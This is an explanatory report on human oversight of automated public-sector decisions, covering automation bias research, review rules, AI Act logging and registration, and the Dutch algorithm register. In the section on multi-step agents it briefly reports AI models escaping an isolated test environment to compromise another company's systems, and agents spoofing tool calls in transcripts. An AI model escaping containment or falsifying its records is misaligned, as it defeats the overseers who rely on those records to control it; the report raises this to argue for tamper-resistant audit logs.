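Making overseers answer for their decisions may help, but the effect seems to depend on what they have to answer for. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this in a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong directions. Different groups were accountable for their overall performance, decision accuracy, response time or performance on a separate tracking task, and one group was not accountable for anything.

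People held accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for response time or tracking did not have this effect. An employer that holds its caseworkers accountable for how many files they process per day should therefore not expect them to check the scores more carefully, even if it supervises them closely.

The evidence is weaker for experienced professionals. In an earlier simulator study, Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that imposing accountability on airline pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, information about responsibility also did not lead people to check more. A reminder that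 "the decision is yours" is probably too weak. It may help if reviewers expect someone to ask how accurate their decisions are.

Under the Polish arrangement, people were asked for reasons only when they disagreed with the computer. The benefits office could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of all files. If a caseworker handles 30 files a day and each explanation takes five minutes, she would spend about 15 minutes a day on explanations, whether she accepts or overrides the scores. If she had to explain only her overrides, she would save five minutes each time she accepted a score. The random sample would also show whether she had any reason for accepting a score besides the score itself.

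### When the overseer takes the blame

Accountability can also go wrong when human operators are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares operators in this position to the crumple zone of a car, which deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, they protect the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

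Blame for an accident can be hard to divide. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, American accident investigators found that her distraction had kept her from reacting in time, but also that Uber's system had not done enough to make sure she was paying attention. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

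The driver was clearly at fault. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that mostly drove itself well, and people are bad at staying alert during such work. An investigation that looked only at her phone use would have left the next driver in the same position. The EDPS recommends that organisations do a root-cause analysis after such failures. If an operator missed an alert, for instance, the organisation should ask why the operator had so many alerts to deal with.

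This is consistent with the finding that accountability for accuracy can reduce errors, provided that the overseer had a real chance to be accurate. A caseworker who had 20 minutes and didn't open the payslips should have to explain why. If she had four minutes to read 11 documents, her manager should have to explain the workload.

Fear of blame can lead people to follow the system or to ignore it. If newspapers write about fraudsters who slipped through, it is safest for the caseworker to act on every high score. After a scandal about honest families who lost their benefits, it may be safer to ignore high scores. In both situations she is protecting herself, and she gives the claimant's documents less weight than she should.

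### Two reviewers

If one overseer is unreliable, an organisation can add a second. Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires this only for remote biometric identification, for example when cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as fingerprint locks. Like other duties for sensitive uses, it applies from December 2027.

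EU or national lawmakers can waive two-person verification for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and these are the areas where a false match can do the most harm. Recital 73 of the Act also allows one of the two people to be the person who operates the system. The article requires them to verify the match "separately", which suggests that each must make their own comparison, but it does not explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer.

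A second reviewer helps less if she relaxes after seeing the first one's approval. Suppose each reviewer alone misses 60% of the system's errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 36% of the errors (0.6 × 0.6), so together they catch 64%, compared with 40% for one reviewer. If the second reviewer instead misses 80% of the errors her colleague has passed, both miss 48% (0.6 × 0.8). If she misses 95% of them, both miss 57%, and the organisation is paying her to catch only three more of every hundred errors.

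Hiding the first answer doesn't make the reviewers fully independent either. Suppose 40% of the errors leave no trace in the file, so nobody can spot them, and each reviewer misses a third of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 60% of all errors, and together they miss about 47% (the untraceable 40% plus a ninth of the other 60%). Giving the second reviewer different information, such as access to another register, may help more than keeping the two reviewers apart.

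A second reviewer also introduces new mistakes. The table assumes two independent reviewers who, like Overseer A, each catch 40% of wrong outputs and override 3.3% of correct ones. As before, the system gives 100 wrong outputs and 900 correct ones.

| Rule | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs overridden | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Two reviewers, one objection is enough | 64 | 59 | 95 |
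| Two reviewers, both must object | 16 | 1 | 85 |
| Two reviewers, a third like them settles disagreements | 35 | 3 | 68 |

The rule that catches the most errors leaves more wrong decisions overall than a single reviewer would. It is the closest to Article 14(5), under which one refusal to confirm a match prevents action. That makes sense if arresting the wrong person is much worse than missing a wanted one. The benefits office could likewise require two people only before it stops a payment. When both kinds of mistake are about equally bad, sending disagreements to a third person works best in this example, though it costs the most.

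#### Evidence from screening and simulators

Breast-cancer screening offers some of the best evidence on double review. Taylor and Potts (2008) combined the results of earlier studies in *Computer Aids and Human Second Reading as Interventions in Screening Mammography* and found that double reading detected about 10% more cancers than single reading. Where readers settled disagreements by consensus or arbitration, they also recalled fewer women for further tests. These readers had no AI output to approve, so the benefit may be smaller if both reviewers see the same wrong AI suggestion.

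Working side by side seems to help less. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flights. Crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation had failed to report and to follow its wrong directions. The crew members worked together, so this doesn't count against independent review, but it is a good reason not to assume that two people working together will check twice as much as one.

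The EDPS recommends the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks important decisions. The second person can review the first one's decision afterwards, which the EDPS considers suitable where there is time for deliberate review. Alternatively, both can judge the case at the same time without knowing each other's answer, which the EDPS says reduces the influence of the first judgment. Schikora, whom the EDPS cites on the principle, tested joint decisions in a laboratory experiment on corruption and found that adding a second decision-maker led to more corrupt choices. Bribery is very different from checking fraud scores, but the result suggests that two people who decide together can persuade each other to make a bad decision.

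Gaube and colleagues found another problem when they documented their hiring example. With two formally designated overseers, each might leave the work to the other, so Gaube and colleagues recommend clearer roles and accountability. They only worked through the example on paper, which doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but finding it took little effort.

### Who may do what

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers deal with individual outputs. Systemic overseers look at many outputs over time and can have the system changed. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual obligations. The table shows the roles in their hiring example, in which an AI system scores recorded job interviews.

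| Layer | Person | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and judge the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Performance measures and scores by group | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems are fairness issues | Warn the others, stop the scoring or suggest solutions |

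The division helps the hiring manager, because nobody expects him to discover from one interview that the system misunderstands people with a certain accent. But in this example he can't stop the system himself, so a pattern he notices may continue to affect applicants until a technician reacts. In the framework's air traffic control example, front-line controllers and supervisors can disable a malfunctioning system. Supervisors also watch how busy each controller is and can split a crowded sector of airspace in two. A supervisor in the benefits office could similarly move files between reviewers.

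Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation's governance. Deployers therefore have to write most of the rules themselves. The benefits office's rules could include the following.

- **Caseload:** a maximum number of files per day, and what happens to the rest when more arrive.
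- **Overriding:** a caseworker may depart from the score without a manager's signature, and has to explain this no more often than she has to explain accepting it.
- **Stopping:** she may set the score aside for all her files if she suspects a fault, and a named person must decide by the next working day whether to suspend it for everyone.
- **Targets:** the office does not use speed or the number of overrides to determine pay or promotion.
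- **Protection:** nobody faces disciplinary action for an override that she made in good faith and based on the file.

The caseload limit should be based on how long a careful check takes. Suppose it takes 25 minutes for a file with a high score and 10 minutes for any other, and one file in five has a high score. The average is then 13 minutes, so a caseworker with 390 minutes a day for files can handle 30 of them. At 40 files, she would have less than 10 minutes for each, which is too little even for a file without a high score. A manager who wants 40 files a day should have to state in writing which checks the caseworker may leave out.

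The ban on override targets also covers minimum targets, which caseworkers could meet by rejecting correct scores.

No experiment mentioned here tested whether such a set of rules reduces wrong decisions. The case for the rules rests mainly on the Polish experience and the simulator studies of accountability, but they would be fairly cheap to try. They have to protect overrides even when these turn out to be wrong. If the office protected only the caseworkers who had been right, caseworkers would still have reason to follow the score whenever they were unsure.

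## What should deployers log, and what can the logs show?

The benefits office can give caseworkers 25 minutes to review a file with a high score and permission to override the score, but it needs records to find out whether they use the time or the permission. The AI system produces a system log automatically, which might show that at 10:42 the system received an application, consulted the tax register and returned a score of 91. An office can have years of these logs without any decision records, which show what the overseer saw and did, such as which documents she opened, what she decided and why.

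*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes an architecture for AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, similarly distinguishes logs from audit records. It treats logs as software output and audit records as evidence that needs rules on storage, access and integrity. It also treats a person's decision as evidence, and the record of that decision includes her identity, her authority, the information shown to her, the time and any changes she made.

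### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It has no such list for other systems, such as those used for fraud scoring or hiring.

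Two other articles, both summarised in *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), determine who keeps the logs. The provider must keep the logs under its control (Article 19), and so must the deployer (Article 26(6)). Each must keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions with internal governance duties under EU law keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

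If the municipality runs the fraud score on its own servers, it probably controls the logs. If the provider runs it as an online service and sends back only a number, the municipality may have no logs to keep. The contract should therefore state how the municipality can obtain the logs and how much notice it will get before the provider deletes them.

Article 26(6) also covers only logs that the AI system generates automatically. If the caseworker types her decision into the municipality's separate case management software, that entry is not part of the AI system's log, and any duty to keep it must come from other law.

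*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and breakdowns in oversight. It proposes also recording changes of authority, oversight checkpoints and who was responsible for the final decision. These records would make the logs more useful, but it is doubtful that the law requires them. Lawmakers explicitly required the names of human verifiers for biometric identification, which suggests that they did not mean to require names everywhere.

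### Six months may be too short

Time limits for discrimination complaints vary a lot. Under Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, a rejected job applicant normally has two months to claim compensation in writing. France's Labour Code allows five years from when the discrimination came to light. A French employer that deleted its logs after six months could therefore face a claim years later without that evidence.

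Even a short deadline doesn't guarantee that the log will still exist when someone needs it. Suppose the benefits office stops a payment on 10 January and the claimant objects within a month. The office rejects her objection in June, and she goes to court in late July. Software that deletes every log after six months would have erased the record of her score on 10 July. The office can prevent this by suspending deletion as soon as someone objects. That won't help people who only learn later that they have reason to object, for instance when a newspaper reveals after 14 months that the score penalised anyone who had recently moved.

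Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, and an office whose decisions people can challenge for two years has a good argument that the appropriate period is longer. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. The office is in the best position if it bases the period on the relevant time limits and records which ones it considered.

### A decision record for the benefits office

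The record below covers one file. The system recommends an investigation for scores of 70 or more.

| Field | Example entry | What the office can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | 4.2, threshold 70 | Whether an update changed the results |
| Inputs | Application, tax data as of 3 March | Whether the score relied on wrong data |
| Judgment before seeing the score | Pay | How the caseworker decides without the system |
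| Score | 91 (investigate) | What the system recommended |
| Information displayed | Score and a warning about a shared address | Whether she could have noticed the error |
| Final decision | Pay | Whether she followed the recommendation |
| Reason | The address is a shelter, and the payslips match the bank statement | Whether she used the file |
| Time taken | 14 minutes | Whether a real check was possible |
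| Later outcome | Employer confirmed the payslips in June | Who was right |

The version number can be hard to record because the provider may have built its product on another company's model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that such providers can lack technical information from the model's developer, which makes oversight harder for the deployer. Kainan and Hershman's log format has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model it actually used.

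To record a caseworker's judgment before they see the score, the office has to hide the score until they have entered a provisional decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI that writes, defends and tests software, recommends this sequence and suggests tracking how often the reviewer and the machine disagree. The sequence takes extra time, so the office might use it for one file in ten. If a caseworker enters "pay", sees a score of 91, switches to "investigate" and the payslips turn out to be genuine, the log shows that the score probably changed a right decision into a wrong one.

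The office also has to record what was on the screen at the time. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, participant Royce Priem points out that nobody can reconstruct this afterwards. For the same reason, the office has to record whether the person could still intervene.

Logs for systems that draft text also need to show whether a reviewer's edit refined the same decision or substituted a different one. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes marking this and keeping the original output with the reviewer's exact changes. Without the mark, a corrected typo and a reversed refusal would both count as overrides.

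#### Which fields are needed to measure errors

To calculate the catch rate and the false override rate, the office needs the system's recommendation, the final decision and the later outcome. Without the outcome, it can only work out how often caseworkers agreed with the system.

The outcome field will often be empty, and the gaps will not be random. Suppose the system gives 200 high scores in a year. Caseworkers override 20 of them, and later checks show that 15 of these overrides were correct. They follow the other 180 and stop the payments. Thirty of these claimants appeal and 12 win. The caseworkers therefore caught 15 of the 27 high scores known to be wrong, or 56%. But nobody knows how many of the 150 people who did not appeal would have won. If 40% of them would have, the same share as among those who appealed, the caseworkers missed another 60 errors and caught only 17% of the total.

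People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the true figure lies in between. However, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that people may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them. Rechecking a random sample of the files that had no appeal would narrow the range.

### What an approval in the log proves

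If the log contains only an approval and a timestamp, the entry looks the same whether a caseworker read 11 documents before agreeing with the score or agreed without opening any.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) explains why proof that nobody has altered a log does not settle yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a human was able to intervene. The answer to that question depends on whether someone had the authority to intervene and enough time to do so at the moment of decision. An ordinary log shows only that an action happened, when it happened and whether the system permitted it.

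In Janssen's view, a record can be used to answer such a question only if it identifies the legally relevant category of each event and the relation between events on which the answer depends. On this view, the benefits office must record that the caseworker had the authority to pay despite the score, and that the payment had not yet stopped when she opened the file. He considers both kinds of information necessary but not sufficient, since a record can contain them and still be false or incomplete. He acknowledges that a bare log may satisfy part of the duty in Article 12, but argues that it may not help an organisation show that the oversight required by Article 14 was possible.

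This argument rests on logic and a few constructed examples. Janssen plans to give the same cases to three panels of experts. One panel would receive a bare log, another a log that also shows where information came from, and the third the full record. If the panel with the bare log answered about as well as the panel with the full record, he would consider his criterion wrong or trivial for this setting. He has not reported any results yet.

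Even the full record would show only that the caseworker could have intervened, not whether she thought about it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of large language models, calls review with such thought substantive and review without it ceremonial. It notes that most independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms took place under simulated conditions.

### Do written reasons improve decisions?

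Asking for a written reason is the most obvious way to get some evidence of thought, and it might also encourage it. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this with students on a data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 gave eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the other four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references.

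A randomly chosen group had to accept or reject each suggestion. A second group also had to give a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only (65 students) | Decision with reason (64 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time of students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
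| Median time of the other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

The reasons seem to have helped students tell good suggestions from bad ones, not just made them more suspicious. The catch rate rose from 35% to 59%, while the share of sound suggestions they rejected did not increase. Sensitivity, calculated roughly from these averages, rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. Clicking on each suggestion separately did not seem to help by itself. In a third group, where students could accept the whole list at once, 32% accepted it all, about the same share as among students who had to decide one by one.

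The reasons were less impressive. Students wrote things like "worth adding", and some gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for every flawed suggestion. Students mentioned that the invented theory was factually wrong in only 14 of their reasons for rejecting it. More often, they rejected it because it contradicted or seemed irrelevant to their argument, so they might have rejected a genuine theory on the same grounds.

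It is also unclear what caused the improvement. Participants may have done better because writing slowed them down, or because being asked for a reason suggested that something was wrong. Half of the suggestions had flaws, far more than in normal use, and the exercise was short and ungraded. A caseworker who has to write 30 reasons a day may soon paste in the same sentence each time. A more specific question, such as which document supports or contradicts the score, would be harder to answer without opening the file. Tao and colleagues recommend prompts of this kind.

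#### Reasons for overrides only

The students had to justify both kinds of decision, so the experiment cannot show what happens when only overrides need a reason. The Polish job centres had such a rule and few overrides, but the counsellors' large caseloads and nervous managers may also explain that.

The UK Home Office appears to have made a similar choice in IPIC, a tool that recommends immigration actions. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about the tool, says officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Lawyers quoted in the group's later complaint say officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, quotes the Home Office as saying that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either.

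Both accounts could be true, because accepting is less work even without a target. The number of correct overrides such a rule prevents is unknown. But it is still a poor choice, because it leaves the office with no record of the reasons for the decisions in which automation bias would do harm.

### Short review times and rare overrides

Very short review times are a reasonable warning sign. A caseworker who approves a score after 40 seconds can't have read the 11 documents in the file, though she may not have needed to if she recognised the address of a shelter. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision, but the office would learn more by also comparing it with the time a competent colleague needs for the same type of file.

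The students' times show why a single cut-off would be unreliable. Whether or not they had to give reasons, students who accepted everything decided faster than the more selective students in their group. But those who accepted everything and had to give reasons took about two minutes, the same as the more selective students who did not have to give reasons. If the benefits office introduced a reason field, caseworkers who never opened the file might look careful by the old cut-off.

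Low override rates need similar caution, because someone who is reviewing can go days without an override. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* claims that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing, which is too strong over short periods. Suppose the score is wrong in 1% of files and a caseworker catches 40% of the errors, so she correctly overrides it in 0.4% of files. Ignoring mistaken overrides, the chance that she makes no overrides in 60 files, or two days' work, is 79% (0.996⁶⁰). Over 1,500 files, or ten weeks, it is about 0.2%. If she still had no overrides by then, she would almost certainly be catching less than 40% of the errors, though the log wouldn't show why.

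Once caseworkers know that someone is watching these figures, they may change the figures without changing how they work. A caseworker can leave a file open longer than she needs to, or override a few scores just above the threshold where nobody will object. The record would then show longer reviews and more overrides, while decisions might get slightly worse. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends combining correction rates and review times with a qualitative look at individual cases. Planted files with known errors are also harder to manipulate, if caseworkers can't recognise them. When a figure looks odd, the office should open some files and talk to the caseworker, since she may be fast because she has 40 files a day.

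### Surveillance, personal data and storage

If a record is detailed enough to check oversight, a manager could also use it to monitor staff minute by minute or rank caseworkers by speed. The office can reduce this risk by showing managers only team figures and letting a designated reviewer see individual records when there is a specific concern.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes how the conflict came up in a company that was preparing for Article 12. The company installed Langfuse, a tool that records calls to language models, and its team could then trace what had happened when customers reported errors. Its logs still lacked the identities of the people who verify results, which Article 12 requires for certain systems. Adding them would have meant changing the login and logging architecture, and might have conflicted with data privacy.

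Protecting claimants' data is a bigger concern than storage space. If 12 caseworkers each handled 30 files a day for 220 working days, the office would create about 79,000 records a year. At half a megabyte each, they would take up about 40 gigabytes, which costs very little to store. But if each record included copies of payslips, leases and medical letters, the office would have a second archive of sensitive documents that someone could steal or misuse.

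The office can instead store a link to each document and a digest, a short code calculated from the document's contents. Recalculating the digest later shows whether anyone has edited the document. A digest can't restore a deleted document, so the office has to keep the original for as long as it keeps the record.

Vendors also sell tools that sign logs so that any change can be detected. In Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, a developer of such a tool concedes that Article 12 does not use the word "tamper-proof", but overstates the case by arguing that logs have no value as evidence if someone could have altered them secretly. Other documents and witnesses can support an ordinary log. For the benefits office, a signature would mainly help in a dispute over whether someone changed a score afterwards, and would not help if the log never recorded what the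 caseworker saw.

### When one decision follows many automated steps

All of this is harder with AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps using software tools. Suppose the office replaces its fraud score with three agents. One reads the income from the payslips, another looks up the tax register, and a third compares the results and recommends stopping the payment. If the first agent misreads €1,300 as €3,100, the caseworker sees a clear mismatch with the tax register and approves the recommendation, and nothing in her decision record looks wrong. Small error rates also add up. If a recommendation takes 12 steps and each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, about 11% of recommendations contain at least one wrong step.

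Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, propose a way to connect the steps to the result. They developed it mainly for AI agents that write software but also apply it to customer support.

1. A program outside the agents' reach records each agent session, including the instructions, the tools used and what they returned.
2. A shared identifier links the sessions, because the final result often has no number of its own when the first one starts.
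3. When the work is finished, the program signs a statement that names the result, the person accountable for it, the models and the tools, and cites each session log by its digest.

With such a statement, an auditor could trace the stopped payment back to the misread payslip. If the payslip reader turned out to be faulty, she could also search for every session that used it and find the decisions that followed.

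The records must be kept out of the agents' reach because agents may interfere with them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review that found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. They also stress that a valid signature does not prove that the records are complete or true, and that any session the program did not capture will be missing. They describe the components of their design but do not report on its use.

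Their statement contains much less about human oversight than about the agents. The field for reviewers holds only a login or an email address, and it is optional for most types of work. In their example of a developer working with a coding agent, the reviewer is also the person accountable for the result. So the benefits office would still need its own decision record, including what the caseworker saw, how long she took and why she agreed.

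The log would also need to record what happens when nobody reviews the case. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* treats an unavailable human as a failure for which the organisation needs a rule, such as asking someone else or stopping the process. If the software continues because no caseworker has answered within ten minutes, the log should distinguish this from an approval.

Some problems arise only from the connection between two steps that are each allowed. In Janssen's example, one agent is allowed to read confidential information about a business deal and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The breach occurs only if the information passes from the first agent to the second. Likewise, one agent in the benefits office might be allowed to read the addresses of women's shelters to protect them, while another assesses fraud. A list of the agents' actions would not show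 whether living in a shelter had made a claimant look suspicious. The office would have to record where each piece of information came from, and even then the link to the source can be lost when an agent summarises several documents.

No caseworker has time to read all these logs for every claim. Kainan and Hershman suggest that another AI model could compare the logs with the organisation's written policies and pass on the cases that need human attention. They acknowledge that any such model also makes mistakes. A caseworker who sees only the cases it selects cannot catch errors in the rest, so the office would also need to give her some cases the model cleared.

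## What does public registration of AI systems achieve?

A log helps only people who know that the system exists. The benefits office has to tell a claimant that it uses the fraud score on her application. Journalists, city councillors and anti-poverty charities don't get this notice because they have no application, but they can look for the system in a public register.

If registration improves human oversight, it does so indirectly. The organisation has to find out which systems it runs, someone has to answer for them, and outsiders can then ask questions. Registration does not itself make a caseworker better at spotting a wrong score. There is much better evidence that it makes organisations identify their systems than that it lets outsiders question them.

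### What public authorities must enter

The European Commission's *Article 49* requires public authorities, EU bodies and anyone acting on their behalf to register themselves in an EU database, select the system there and register their use of it before they use a high-risk system from Annex III. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database confirm that private deployers have no such duty. The public will therefore be able to see that a company sells a credit-scoring model, but not which banks use it.

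The provider has to register the system first, which keeps the deployer's form short. The left column of the table follows the European Commission's *Annex VIII*.

| What the deployer must enter | What the benefits office might write |
|---|---|
| Its name, address and contact details | The municipality's details |
| The name and contact details of the person submitting the information | The official who filled in the form |
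| A link to the provider's entry | The page for the fraud score |
| A summary of the findings of the fundamental rights impact assessment | "People who move often may receive high scores. A trained caseworker reviews every case." |
| A summary of the data protection impact assessment, where applicable | Which registers the system consults, and the main privacy risks |

None of the five fields is specifically about human oversight. The impact assessment has to describe it, but the office only has to enter a summary of the findings, and could leave out the caseload and the rules for overriding a score. The provider's entry may be more useful because it includes the instructions for use, which have to describe the oversight measures. If a councillor reads there that a caseworker should compare every high score with the original documents, she can ask whether the office allows enough time for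 that.

Under Article 26(8), a public authority that finds that a high-risk system it plans to use is not in the database must not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor. This gives providers that want public-sector customers a strong commercial reason to register. But registration is not approval, because the provider writes its own entry and Article 26(8) only requires the authority to check that the entry exists.

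#### The closed section

AI systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Deployers in these areas enter only the first three items in the table, so even those authorities won't find a summary of either impact assessment there. Providers leave out the instructions for use and the description of the system's data and logic. Systems used in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, are registered nationally instead.

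The European Commission's *Article 71* also requires the database to include the names and contact details of the people who are responsible for registering the system and have legal authority to represent the provider or deployer. It requires the public part to be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a researcher could download all the entries and compare them.

#### What changed in 2026

The 2026 amendment kept the deployers' five fields and shortened one of the providers' forms. A provider whose system falls into a sensitive area can conclude that the system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must still register it. Under the earlier text, which Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces, the provider also had to summarise its grounds for that conclusion and list the member states where the system was available. The amendment deleted both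 items, so the provider now only has to state which of the legal conditions it relies on.

The European Union justifies this in the recitals as a way to reduce costs, and notes that providers must still document their assessment and that authorities should be able to request it. Journalists can't request it in the same way, so they will see that a provider considers its system exempt but not the reasons, which they would need in order to object. The Commission's first draft would have left them with even less information, because it proposed dropping a registration duty for providers altogether, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package*.

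The amendment also left it slightly unclear when Article 49 takes effect. It postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not mention Article 49, so the article may formally apply already, although there is hardly anything to register under it yet.

It is too early to judge the database. The European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* was online in August 2026 in a version labelled "POC" (presumably for "proof of concept"). The Commission says it provides "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", but this overstates its coverage, because most private deployers never have to register. The European Commission's *Deployments* page listed 22 uses, which look like test data. One deployer is called "Demo Deployer", and a police department is listed as the user of an education system.

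### The Dutch register and the scandal behind it

The Netherlands has had a working national register since December 2022. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the register followed the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied heavily on algorithms to identify suspected fraudsters and falsely accused thousands of people. The tax authorities scored applications for risk, with nationality among the inputs, and the officials who checked the highest-scoring applications were not told why the model had picked them. Many parents had to repay entire benefits over small mistakes, which left them with debts of tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

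A register might not have prevented this. An entry that read "the model selects applications for a manual check" would have looked harmless. One that listed nationality as an input might have exposed the problem years earlier, so much depends on which details organisations must register. No entry about the model would have revealed the harsh repayment rules, which caused much of the damage once officials had decided that a family was in the wrong.

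The register has grown quickly. The first two figures in the table come from Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024). The third comes from a government letter on Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's site for official publications, and the last two come from the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

| Date | Algorithm descriptions in the register |
|---|---|
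| December 2022 | 109 |
| February 2024 | 291 |
| January 2025 | 675 |
| July 2025 | 1,034 |
| June 2026 | 1,450 |

By June 2026, 513 organisations had joined the Algorithm Register. Only 41 of its descriptions were about high-risk AI systems, while 653 were about "impactful algorithms" and 757 about other algorithms. The impactful algorithms matter because a simple program can harm people as easily as a sophisticated one. One entry describes a decision tree that helps the Dutch health inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first. Because people wrote its rules, it may not count as AI under the AI Act and might never appear in the EU database. The Dutch data protection authority makes the same point about scope in a statement that Privacy-Web reposted as *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*. It adds that the EU database focuses on the products that suppliers offer,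 whereas algorithm registers should show what organisations use in their work.

The list of entries shows each algorithm's category, its status and whether the organisation has carried out an impact assessment. The full descriptions have a field for human intervention, which the EU form for deployers lacks. But some fields are voluntary, and Dutch senators asked the government who checks that organisations fill in the relevant fields properly, according to a document on Officiële bekendmakingen.

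Other governments ask about oversight more directly than the EU does. Amsterdam and Helsinki, which opened city registers in 2020, gave human oversight its own heading in their entries. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public bodies to describe how officials use a tool's output, what training they need and how people can appeal. But departments were slow to use it. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that they had published only 33 records by January. US federal agencies publish an inventory of their AI uses, and the 2024 edition listed more than 1,700.

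### How many systems are missing?

Someone has to count AI systems independently of a register to know how complete it is. The Netherlands Court of Audit came close to this for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), when it asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they used or had used. They listed 433, of which only 5% were in the register.

The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), counts 22 registered systems out of 433, or 5%. The 433 include 167 running experiments and 141 systems that the organisations had already stopped using. Only 120 were in use, so the register covered at most 22 of those, or 18%. The organisations did not have to register every system, and the government's own deadline for registering impactful systems was still more than a year away. An outsider could therefore have learned little from the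 register in 2024, but the 5% is not a rate of rule-breaking. Senators nevertheless quoted it as a figure for high-risk systems, according to a letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate.

The true share could also be lower than 5%, because the auditors did not check whether the lists that organisations reported were complete. An office that has forgotten about a system will leave it out of both the survey and the register.

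As far as later government letters show, the auditors have not repeated the count, but the letters give some idea of the backlog. According to a 2025 letter from the finance ministry, copied on berthub.eu, the Tax Administration had 84 impactful algorithms. It had dealt with 39, which led to 35 published descriptions, and 45 were still waiting. The Benefits Service, which handles childcare benefits, planned to register its algorithms only in 2026, according to the same letter on Officiële bekendmakingen. The service most closely associated with the scandal was therefore due to register after the rest of the ministry. In August 2025, the cabinet acknowledged that progress was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's summary, *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

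Municipalities vary even more. In June 2026, more than 140 of the 342 on the dashboard had no entries, among them Maastricht and Zwolle, while Amsterdam had 69. These differences probably reflect how diligently municipalities register their algorithms as much as how many they use. Asten, with about 17,000 people, had 13 entries, while Eindhoven, with roughly a quarter of a million, had 6. A resident of Maastricht can't tell whether the city uses no relevant algorithms or has not yet described them. A register could easily remove this ambiguity by letting an organisation state that it has looked for relevant algorithms and found none.

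A complete list could still be uninformative. "An employee always makes the final decision" would count as a description of oversight, although it would have been just as true of the Polish job centres. Someone could check whether each entry in a sample states if the official may depart from the output without asking anyone and how long she has for a case. Parliament would learn more from the number of entries that state both than from the total number of entries.

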